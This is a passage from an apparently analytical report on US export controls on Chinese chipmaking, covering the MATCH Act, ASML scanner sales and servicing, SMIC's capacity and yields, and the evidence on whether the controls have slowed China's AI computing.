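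The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power there, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show to users, if the company files a notice with BIS. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, whose business depends on such systems. An inspector would struggle to tell whether a cluster used to rank videos was later used to train a chatbot.

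How much capacity Chinese firms lose depends on licensing and enforcement, and there was little evidence about either by early December. A House disclosure on 19 November showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, nearly as much capacity as Chinese firms were renting in total. BIS had returned the applications without a decision. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of rented capacity that the rule stops in practice adds slightly over a month to the delay in China's most advanced computing by the end of 2028.

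### What the closed routes mean for SMIC

If developers lost all 1.2 million rented H100 equivalents, they would need about 2.4 million Ascend 950s to replace them. After packaging losses, the logic dies would take around 72,000 SMIC wafers, or 6,000 a month for a year. The accelerators would also need ten times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC to provide for Huawei in 2026. Huawei couldn't finish the accelerators without that memory, so SMIC would get few of the extra orders for chips that use HBM.

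The extra demand would reach SMIC through the 950PR, which doesn't compete for HBM. Another 6,000 wafers a month would raise Huawei's needs from 14,500 to 20,500, slightly above Nikkei's ceiling for the whole country. SMIC's capacity could therefore limit the supply of chips for processing prompts, as memory limits the supply of chips for training. Developers would also be replacing general-purpose Nvidia chips with one that is good mainly at processing prompts.

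Closing the foundry route adds less to SMIC's queue. By early 2026, Alibaba and Baidu had sold a total of about 670,000 accelerators over several years. SMIC would need roughly 8,000–21,000 wafers to make that many, depending on die size. Phone and car chips that lose access to TSMC's 7 nm to 16 nm processes could add more, but nobody has published their volumes.

SMIC can't respond quickly in any case. JP Morgan's analysts, cited by 3DTested, estimate that it takes six months to turn a wafer into finished chips and two more to package and assemble them. If SMIC started a wafer on the day the rule took effect, the accelerators would be ready in July 2027, five months after the deadline for data centres abroad. To start many more wafers, SMIC would probably also need American machines that it can't get under the tool controls.

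## Chinese-made tools and the dispute over tighter controls

Chinese factories that can't buy foreign machines can buy local ones if they are good enough. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein's estimate in the Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times. Both sides use this growth in the dispute over the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict as much equipment as the United States does. Critics argue that a wider ban would give Chinese toolmakers more customers. Supporters want to act while China still can't replace foreign machines, especially ASML's immersion scanners.

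### Where Chinese tools are good enough

Bernstein's figure covers every chip factory in China, and most of them make older chips, so Chinese machines probably make up a smaller share of the equipment on SMIC's advanced lines. At least until 2024, Chinese toolmakers grew without shrinking foreign suppliers' business. A House investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill by amuse on X.

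Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, sells etching, deposition and cleaning machines. AMEC specialises in etching and Piotech in deposition. Hwatsing makes polishing machines, Kingsemi makes machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it, and Skyverse makes inspection machines.

Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching, and AMEC has supplied etching machines to TSMC. This strength helps SMIC a good deal, because quadruple patterning repeats the etching and deposition steps many times. But SMIC still needed foreign machines for these steps, according to CSIS's sources. Its shortage of machines suggests that Naura and AMEC could not supply everything it needed.

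Drafts of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* suggest where Congress thinks the gaps are. The U.S. Senate's version (2026) lists immersion scanners; machines that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory; cryogenic etching machines, which cool the wafer to cut very deep, narrow holes; and machines that deposit cobalt, a metal used in fine wiring.

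Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign parts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version a House committee approved, lists components that might need controls, such as the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat and the radio-frequency generators that power the plasma in an etching machine. A factory that switches from a Lam Research machine to a Chinese one may therefore still rely on an American or Japanese part inside it.

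Under the Senate bill, China would count as able to make a type of machine for itself only if Chinese suppliers could meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries the bill targets. Chipmakers elsewhere would also have to consider the Chinese machine at least as good a choice as the market leader's, given its cost, speed, reliability and precision. The average local share is just over a quarter, so few types of machine are likely to pass this test.

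### Chinese lithography machines

SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, has been trying for over twenty years to build competitive scanners. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that nobody had confirmed that SMEE's immersion scanner was being used in production, and that China had no equivalent of ASML's machines for volume production.

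The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine made by Yuliangsheng, another Shanghai company. Chinese companies have since begun to build a few scanners, though CXMT and YMTC preferred not to wait for them.

Besides printing a usable pattern in a trial, a scanner for volume production has to print wafers quickly for months and align every exposure accurately with the last. Even the NXT:1980i's small alignment error is about a quarter of the gap between the lowest wires in SMIC's N+3 process. A Chinese machine with twice that error would probably be useless for those wires, but it could still print less demanding layers or work on a 28 nm line, which would free an ASML scanner for 7 nm chips. Such machines could therefore raise SMIC's advanced output if Yuliangsheng or SMEE could build enough of them.

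China is further behind in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### What the MATCH Act would restrict

Members of the House introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced their version on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by a vote of 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

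The bill combines two kinds of control. The first applies to listed machines anywhere in China, including all immersion DUV scanners. This would overrule BIS's 2024 decision to exclude older immersion scanners from its nationwide requirement.

The second kind applies to listed factories and covers almost any equipment, because it extends to foreign machines that contain a chip made with US technology. The list would include factories that make advanced chips and every facility of certain named companies, whatever those facilities make. SMIC could therefore no longer buy machines for a 28 nm line that BIS refuses to let it buy for a 7 nm line in another building.

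The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, also treats the plants of Chinese toolmakers as listed factories and names ten of these companies, including Naura, AMEC, Piotech and SMEE. The bill would bar foreign suppliers from selling them components, restricting Chinese-made tools as well as the imports they replace.

Both versions exempt existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the targeted countries, such as Samsung's in Xi'an and TSMC's in Nanjing.

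| | U.S. Senate bill | U.S. House of Representatives committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Chipmakers covered by name or by reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, if US controls already restrict them |
| Servicing machines at listed factories | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, with no express policy of refusal |
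| Expiry | None | After five years |

If an ally doesn't adopt matching controls in time, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to that country's machines. The Senate bill gives an administration more room to avoid this than the House committee text does. Under the Senate bill, the controls apply only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. Under the House committee text, they apply unless officials certify that every ally has complied. The committee text also forbids officials to use the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

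The Dutch government is already counting on some discretion. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the administration can choose whether to implement the act, according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The Senate's wording would make that choice easier.

### The defence bill

Congress rarely passes a bill like this as a standalone measure, so its sponsors tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Zhang (2026) reported in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Republican chairmen of three House committees jointly called for this on 12 November 2026. The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the act's restrictions to equipment for advanced chips.

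Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the final package. People familiar with the talks told her that the three bills had changed little. The only change she reported to the MATCH Act softened its servicing ban to let ASML and others service restricted machines with US permission.

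Congress had not yet published the combined text, so the deadline for allies was uncertain. The Economist gave it as eight months, which matches the House committee text. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 under the Senate version or the end of August under the House version. The extensions would add up to three months under the Senate version and two under the House version. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

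### The allies and Beijing

The Netherlands objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell. The Dutch foreign ministry called the act's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Sjoerdsma said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML is based. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist, and said he would write to Congress, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*. He also planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

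The European Commission objected publicly for the first time on 30 November. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, not impose them. In private he urged ministers to keep their tone moderate, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), which relays reporting by *Politico*. European governments had assumed for months that Trump would stop the bill. A senior official from one member state said that when they complained to the White House, it replied that the bill was Congress's idea.

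Japan has been quieter. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would all lose sales, but Japanese contacts with Congress suggested that the sponsors might give way on some of the broader provisions. Pete Ricketts, the Republican who leads the bill in the Senate, answered "no" when *Politico* asked if he would accept milder terms to protect European industry.

China has called the bill "technological terrorism". In July, Beijing had already denounced the plan to use the defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). It also adopted decrees in 2026 that set heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If ASML has promised to maintain a scanner in Shanghai and US law forbids it, the company will break one country's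 law or the other's.

### Why supporters focus on DUV

FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports tighter controls, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". One company makes most of the machines, Chinese factories can't make chips at 28 nm or below economically without them, and China has no proven substitute. Senator Pete Ricketts's office says in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) that the aim is to keep adversaries from buying chokepoint tools that they can't build themselves.

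Supporters also argue that the current rules are unfair to American toolmakers. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT*, which endorses the act, repeats the toolmakers' complaint that allied rivals can still make sales that are forbidden to American firms. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, adds that the Dutch have no lasting market in China to protect, because Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out.

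After the Dutch restrictions of 2023, Chinese buyers turned to ASML's older NXT:1980i rather than to machines from the Chinese manufacturer SMEE. The partial ban shifted demand to the next-best foreign machine, which is a good reason for any ban to cover the whole class of machines.

However, a ban on new scanners would come late, because Chinese chipmakers already own 343 immersion machines. At one scanner for every 500 advanced wafers a month, China's present output needs only about 40 of them. The ban would matter more for China's reported goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, which would need about 200 scanners. That is more than half of the machines, which memory makers and 28 nm lines also use. Smaller nodes would need still more scanners, because they repeat the patterning on more layers.

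The waiting period could also set off another buying rush, like the one before the 2023 restrictions. Under both versions of the act, US officials could extend the deadline only after explaining what they had done to prevent stockpiling. But the Dutch government now requires export licenses for every immersion model, so it could stop a rush itself.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese replacements?

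Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued in October 2026 that the proposed restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing technology. The growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2021 fits that view, because the main controls all date from this period. But Beijing was pushing its factories to buy local machines regardless of the controls. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that the authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The controls probably strengthened that policy and made factories more willing to accept worse machines. Nobody knows how much Chinese toolmakers would have grown without the controls.

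The EUV ban is the longest test of Dassen's argument. In 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, blocked ASML's first EUV sale to a Chinese customer. Seven years later China had a prototype EUV machine but none in production. The ban has therefore worked for at least seven years, but it presumably also helped the prototype project find money and engineers. That project could produce a future competitor to ASML, though China might have tried to create one anyway.

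Immersion DUV is older technology than EUV, and Chinese companies are closer to mastering it, so replacements could arrive sooner than for EUV. Chinese toolmakers have advanced most in etching and deposition, where many of their customers could try their machines alongside foreign ones. In lithography, the same customers kept buying from ASML for as long as they could, so SMEE and Yuliangsheng had little chance to learn in busy factories. If ASML could no longer sell to them, Chinese chipmakers would have to accept the local scanner and help improve it. This is the critics' best argument, and past bans on DUV machines don't show whether it is right, because each left a good foreign model on sale.

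The act's supporters can reply that it also cuts off parts. A scanner needs a light source and very precise optics, and the House committee text mentions both as possible targets. A Chinese company can take apart an ASML scanner and learn how it works without being able to make the lenses. The parts ban would slow Chinese-made replacements only if allied suppliers complied, including ASML's German suppliers, such as Zeiss and Trumpf.

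### Research budgets and ordinary chips

Critics also argue that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. ASML earned 29.1% of its net sales in China in 2025, or about €9.5 billion of €32.7 billion. IO+ gives 33%, but that is China's share of machine sales, excluding servicing. ASML expects about 20% for 2026, and the figure for the first nine months was 19%.

Dassen has estimated that a full servicing ban would cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be a loss of €4.6–4.9 billion, several times the $1–1.5 billion usually cited for Chinese service revenue alone, so he was probably also counting lost sales of new machines. Other critics estimate that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales is at risk.

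Losing about a sixth of its operating income would hurt ASML, but it wouldn't force the company to cut research, since most of the profit would remain. ASML's revenue grew in 2025 while China's share of it fell, because customers elsewhere bought more. The risk is greater for Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, which depend more on China and face more competition. American toolmakers would also lose sales they can still make, because the act would require a licence to sell the listed machines to any Chinese-owned factory.

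Past controls don't help much in judging this cost, because they didn't reduce the toolmakers' Chinese revenue. Sales to Chinese state-owned companies nearly tripled in the two years after the first big package of controls. The MATCH Act would restrict some of the machines behind that growth, so toolmakers can't count on the same result.

The third objection is that the sales ban would restrict the supply of ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, according to The Economist. Without new DUV machines, its factories couldn't expand that output, and supplies of older types of memory would also tighten at a time of very high prices. This is plausible over several years. In the short run, it is hard to reconcile with the argument that the ban comes too late to matter, because both depend on how many spare machines Chinese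 firms have. CXMT and YMTC have about three years' worth of scanners in reserve, so the ban is unlikely to tighten memory supplies before about 2030. A 28 nm factory without such a reserve would be affected sooner.

On 16 October three trade groups, including SEMI, which represents chip-equipment makers, urged Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments, partly because technical definitions fixed in law go out of date. The amuse on X essay objects that the act would weaken the president's negotiating position. If Jetten offered to stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced plants at once, in exchange for case-by-case licences for older factories, the act might prevent Trump from accepting, even if the deal restricted SMIC's advanced lines sooner. That is a fair criticism of the House committee text, but the Senate version leaves Trump more room because officials could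 decline to certify that diplomacy had failed.

### What a servicing ban would do to SMIC

Restricting servicing would have more effect than restricting sales, because Chinese factories already have the scanners. Without ASML's maintenance, their yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. Lenses and stages drift, parts wear out, and engineers have to recalibrate the machines to keep successive exposures aligned. Factories making the finest patterns would suffer first because they have the least room for error.

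The effect would also depend on the size of the chip. In the simple model used earlier, yield falls exponentially with defect density $D$ and die area $S$. If poorer maintenance raised the defect density by $\Delta D$, the number of good dies per wafer would fall to a fraction

$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = e^{-\Delta D \cdot S}$$

of its former level. Nobody has published an estimate of $\Delta D$, but suppose that SMIC's defect density rose from 0.14 to 0.20 per square centimetre. A wafer of Kirin 9030 phone chips (1.4 cm²) would then yield 8% fewer good dies. The loss would be 21% for the Ascend 950's dies (4 cm²) and 33% for the much larger dies in the 910C. A servicing ban would therefore fall hardest on AI chips, as its supporters intend.

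SMIC could limit the damage by stripping idle scanners for parts, buying spares before the ban starts, and hiring engineers who know the machines. A lithography veteran who uses the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told The Economist that the maintenance work would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build scanners. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect data from them, and so learn things it cannot learn while ASML is there.

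The October 2022 rule stopped unlicensed American engineers from servicing SMIC's advanced lines. SMIC still brought out its N+2 and N+3 processes afterwards, though the loss of American service may help explain why its output stayed so low. Losing ASML's service would probably be worse, because Chinese toolmakers have engineers for etching machines but almost none with experience of immersion scanners in volume production.

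If the controls took effect between the end of May and the end of October 2027, yields would start to fall between mid-2028 and the spring of 2029. By then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may no longer be the tightest limit on Huawei's output, so losing logic dies would matter more than today. The ban could also slow the growth of memory supply, since CXMT uses the same scanners and the Senate bill lists the machines that make the vertical connections in HBM.

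The softened version would leave most of this to US licensing decisions. The US government could let ASML maintain scanners on 28 nm lines but not at SMIC's advanced plants, which would limit AI chip production without reducing the supply of car chips. It could also approve nearly everything as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

A servicing ban would increase the need for foreign foundries without giving Chinese designers much more access to them. Huawei would need 27% more wafers from SMIC to get the same number of good Ascend 950 dies in the example above, and it can't legally order them from TSMC. Other designers of AI accelerators would face the presumption of refusal that has applied since 19 November 2026. SMIC might give Huawei priority and turn away designers of phone, car and networking chips, who would then apply for licences to use TSMC or Samsung. Any rise in foreign orders caused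 by the ban would therefore most likely come from ordinary chips, and would be limited to what BIS allowed.

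## Evidence on whether the controls work

The argument over the MATCH Act would be easier to settle if people agreed on what the existing controls have achieved. They disagree partly because they measure success differently. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, discusses how to measure it.

### What counts as success

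The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a think tank that supports the controls, wants them to raise China's costs and "delay and degrade" its ability to train leading AI models. Neither aim requires China to stop making advanced chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats the controls and American industrial policy as two halves of one strategy and proposes judging both by the gap in computing power between the United States and China. By that test, the controls can work even if Chinese factories improve every year, provided American computing power grows faster.

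Critics tend to apply a stricter test, which is whether the controls denied China advanced chips. In *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, Klement (2026) counts Huawei's 2023 phone as proof of failure because it appeared within a year of the sanctions and contained the kind of chip they were meant to deny. That is a fair criticism if denial was the aim, but if the aim was to raise costs, the chip is evidence in the controls' favour, since SMIC had to make it by multi-patterning. SMIC also had a 7 nm process before October 2022, so the phone is poor evidence of the October rule's effect either way.

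In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but at parity with China in AI models.

| Possible aim | Relevant fact | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer advanced chips | Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 accelerators to equal 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's | Yes in quantity, though China still makes 7 nm-class chips |
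| Higher cost | Huawei's 950DT costs about six times as much as Nvidia's B300 per unit of arithmetic | Yes |
| Delay | SMIC's newest process is about as dense as one that TSMC introduced in 2020 | Yes, but the tool controls may not be the main cause |
| Weaker AI models | Rhodium's analysts see parity | Apparently not, as of mid-2026 |
| Less military use | No public data | Unknown |

The last row is a problem for the US government because BIS justified the 2022 rule on military grounds. An army probably needs far fewer accelerators than a company serving a chatbot to millions of people, so a modest flow of smuggled chips might be enough. None of the studies below measures whether it is. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports critics' complaint that broad restrictions impose costs without "clearly defined or measurable security gains".

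### What happened to American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures what happens to American companies when BIS puts their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. That is a narrower subject than the headline of bne IntelliNews' August 2024 article on the study, *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired*, which attributed that verdict to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

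The researchers collected 732 listed Chinese organisations by hand and matched them with a commercial database of who supplies whom. This gave them 92 Chinese targets and 176 American suppliers that were selling to those targets around the time of the listing. They compared each supplier with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

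The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as BIS intended. They also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones, possibly because they feared that these customers would pass the goods on to listed ones. They didn't find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and $130 billion altogether.

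The listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and non-American companies that sold to them earned more, so the listed firms found substitutes. The study has no data on how good the substitutes were, so an etching machine that ruins more wafers than the one it replaced would count as a full replacement.

These results are limited as evidence about chips. The share-price events run from 2010 to 2022, so nearly all predate the October 2022 rule, and the targets are mostly in telecommunications, transport and electronics. The database relies on filings, press reports and company websites, so it would miss a supplier that a Chinese firm wanted to hide. The $130 billion is the loss investors expected, and they may have been wrong.

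Crosignani and colleagues also left out of their yearly comparisons the 17 of 156 cases in which the customer's first listing did not cause the supplier's largest fall in share price. This choice favours finding harm, though they say the results look similar but noisier with those cases included. The findings matter a good deal for whether the controls are worth their cost to American firms, but they don't show that the controls failed to hold China back.

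### Where China bought its machines

The closest study of the tool controls is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre. It uses monthly data on exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia from January 2017 to August 2024, and follows 32 customs codes for chips, wafers and chipmaking machines through four rounds of US controls. The rounds in June 2020 and August 2022 covered only chips, and machines were added in October 2022 and late 2023.

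Their method compares changes along three lines at once. Let $\Delta$ be the change in exports (in logarithms) after a control takes effect, $T$ the products it targets, $U$ similar products it leaves alone, $C$ China and $O$ other destinations. In simplified form, the estimated effect is

$$\beta = (\Delta_{T,C} - \Delta_{T,O}) - (\Delta_{U,C} - \Delta_{U,O})$$

The subtractions remove the effects of events such as a worldwide boom in etching machines or a general slump in trade with China. A value of $\beta$ means a proportional change of $e^\beta - 1$, so the estimate of 0.508 for other countries' tool exports means a rise of 66%.

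| Exporter | Chipmaking machines to China | Chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | Down 22–36% |
| Six other economies, combined | Up 66% | No significant change |
| Singapore | Up 94% | Up 37% |
| Taiwan | Down 38% | Down 26% |

The EU's exports of machines to China rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%. The increase across all six economies was worth about $11.5 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that the controls changed where China bought its equipment but did not reduce how much it bought.

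The estimate for US machines is more surprising, a rise of about 19% with a margin of error from roughly −5% to +49%, so a large fall is unlikely. Customs data probably understate American sales as well, because Applied Materials and Lam Research also build machines in Singapore and Malaysia. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* used company accounts instead and found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. China bought more from nearly every supplier, rather than just replacing American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones.

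#### Why the 66% may be too high

The method can't separate the effect of the controls from a surge in Chinese demand for the machines they target. China was building many new factories, and its chipmakers were rushing to buy before the next restriction, both reasons for such a surge. The rise in other countries' exports became clear about eight months after a control took effect. For the October 2022 rule, that was mid-2023, when Chinese buyers were hurrying to get Dutch scanners before Dutch licensing began in September. Some of the rise attributed to the American controls therefore came from buyers anticipating the Dutch ones.

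Bonnet and colleagues tested a stricter version that allows for changing Chinese demand within broader product groups. This lowers the estimate from 0.508 to 0.313, which corresponds to a rise of about 37%. The rise is still large, but the gap between the two estimates shows roughly how much the result depends on assumptions about demand.

They found a much bigger response to the 2023 round of controls (74%) than to the 2022 round (28%). They attribute the difference partly to the wider scope of the later rules, but their account of the 2023 round wrongly includes the HBM controls and about 140 Entity List additions, which BIS introduced in December 2024, after their data end. Their other explanation, fear of further controls, seems better.

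The customs codes are the most serious weakness. A code for lithography machines doesn't distinguish an old scanner for a 28 nm line from the best immersion model, so the total can rise while the quality of what China receives falls. CSIS thinks that is what happened, with the controls pushing Chinese demand towards less sophisticated machines. The same problem affects chips. Bonnet and colleagues convert their estimates into an equivalent export tax,

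$$\tau = -\frac{\Delta X / X}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta X/X$ is the proportional change in exports and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly buyers react to price. With $\varepsilon = 5$, a 21.6% fall in US chip exports equals a tax of only 4.3%. For a rule that stopped sales of Nvidia's best accelerators altogether, that is tiny, because the codes mix a few forbidden chips with many permitted ones.

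Klement treats a chart in the study as strong evidence that the controls failed. He reads it as an 18% rise in China's share of the world chip market between 2017 and 2023, while Bonnet and colleagues describe a jump of up to 18 percentage points in world output during 2023 alone, which is hard to believe. Either way, the chart counts both older and advanced chips, and Bonnet and colleagues say they lack the data by node that would show whether the controls held back China's most advanced production.

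#### Chips from Taiwan

Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by about a quarter relative to its other chip exports, whereas one would expect a rise if the tool controls had sent Chinese designers to foreign foundries. The fall is consistent with the slow growth of TSMC's Chinese revenue, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Taiwan's chip exports to other places boomed with AI, so exports to China would have fallen in relative terms even in a normal year. The chip controls were also blocking some orders at the time, and many Taiwanese chips enter China only for assembly into foreign companies' phones.

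### Did the controls speed up Chinese innovation?

Press reports in September 2026 claimed that US export controls had helped China remove bottlenecks in its technology supply chain. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) relays a Morgan Stanley analysis of 229 companies that listed between 2022 and 2026 on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology firms. According to 24tv.ua's *Санкції США мали неочікувано корисний ефект для Китаю, показують дані Morgan Stanley*, nearly a fifth of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on removing a foreign bottleneck, compared with under a tenth in 2022. The share contributing more broadly to Chinese self-sufficiency rose from 41% to about 60%.

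The analysis measures which companies raise money, and a company can list years before it has a competitive product. It doesn't cover machine sales or the yields of factories that use the machines. Chinese regulators also influence who may list, so a rising share could reflect their preferences as much as the number of good firms. There is no comparison group, such as Chinese companies in fields without controls. The figures also seem inconsistent. The analysts counted 21 bottleneck firms in 2026, 19 of them in semiconductors. If 21 is nearly a fifth of that year's listings, over 100 companies listed in 2026, almost half of the five-year total. That may be correct, or the 21 may cover a longer period.

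The 24tv.ua article also says that China would no longer need American hardware even if the US lifted every restriction. That is hard to reconcile with the applications by ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million Nvidia H200s.

There are few academic studies of innovation, and their findings are mixed. Bonnet and colleagues cite a study that found more innovation at targeted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports, and less at their American suppliers. But a CSIS study of thirty firms found no harm to innovation, according to a footnote in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The samples differ, and an effect on small suppliers could easily go undetected among large companies.

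*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses patent filings and a method similar to that of Bonnet and colleagues. American applications to the Chinese patent office fell by 12–40% in restricted fields compared with other fields. Chinese inventors' applications to that office did not fall significantly, although Chinese companies seem to have filed less overseas. An American firm that has lost its Chinese market has less reason to pay for patent protection there, so the fall in American applications doesn't necessarily mean that less knowledge reached Chinese engineers.

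### How large is the computing gap?

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from about 5 to 26 times because they compare different things.

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and thought the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Epoch AI's specifications are consistent with the current range, since Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the arithmetic performance of Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Nvidia's annual output at about 26 times Huawei's.

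What Chinese developers can actually use is much closer to the American total, because it includes imported, smuggled and rented chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares all the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. It models two policies:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
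|---|---|---|---|
| Trump strikes deals and lets Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement on renting and smuggling, and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is the same under both policies, raising the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 7 to 12 leaves Chinese firms with about 40% less in 2027. By 2030, the growth of Chinese chip production matters more than policy on finished chips. Under strict enforcement, fast growth would give Chinese developers over three times as much computing power as slow growth. Rhodium thinks Washington will probably follow a course between the two policies.

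A gap isn't a measure of what the controls did. American cloud companies spend far more than Chinese ones, and would be ahead without any controls. Roughly, if $S$ is spending on accelerators and $P$ the average price of a unit of computing power,

$$\frac{C_{US}}{C_{CN}} = \frac{S_{US}}{S_{CN}} \times \frac{P_{CN}}{P_{US}}$$

If Chinese firms pay twice as much per unit, as they do for the Ascend 950PR compared with a B300, a sixfold gap would consist of a twofold difference in price and a threefold difference in spending. The controls directly increase the price difference. They may also increase the spending difference, because a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it, but part of that difference exists because American firms have more money.

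### No China without controls to compare with

Nobody can observe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed after 2022 without the controls. The studies above instead compare products, companies or destinations, which works for trade flows and share prices but not for the question people care about most, which is how many good chips SMIC would be making by now without the controls. For that question, analysts use substitutes for the missing comparison, each with its own distortions.

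#### The gap before 2022

TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, and SMIC had a process of that class by mid-2022, four years later. SMIC's N+3, which appeared in late 2025, is slightly denser than the N6 process TSMC introduced in 2020. By this measure, China's lag grew from four years to five.

But China already faced controls before October 2022. The Dutch had blocked exports of EUV machines, and BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, with a presumption that it would refuse tools needed only at 10 nm and below. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) notes that SMIC reached 7 nm anyway, with machines designed for 14 nm and older. The longer lag may owe more to the EUV ban, which starts to constrain chipmakers at just this point, than to BIS's 2022 controls.

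Other distortions have the opposite effect. SMIC and its neighbours got machines through early purchases and gaps in the rules, so N+3 is weak evidence of what SMIC could have done if the rules had worked as written. TSMC's dies in Huawei's Ascends also made Chinese manufacturing look closer to the frontier than it was.

#### Fields without controls

China dominates the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, though the United States never put export controls on either. CSIS cites this as evidence against the claim that controls cause self-reliance, since China replaced foreign suppliers without them. Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips, but CSIS accepts that solar machines are much simpler and that this is the biggest difference between the two industries.

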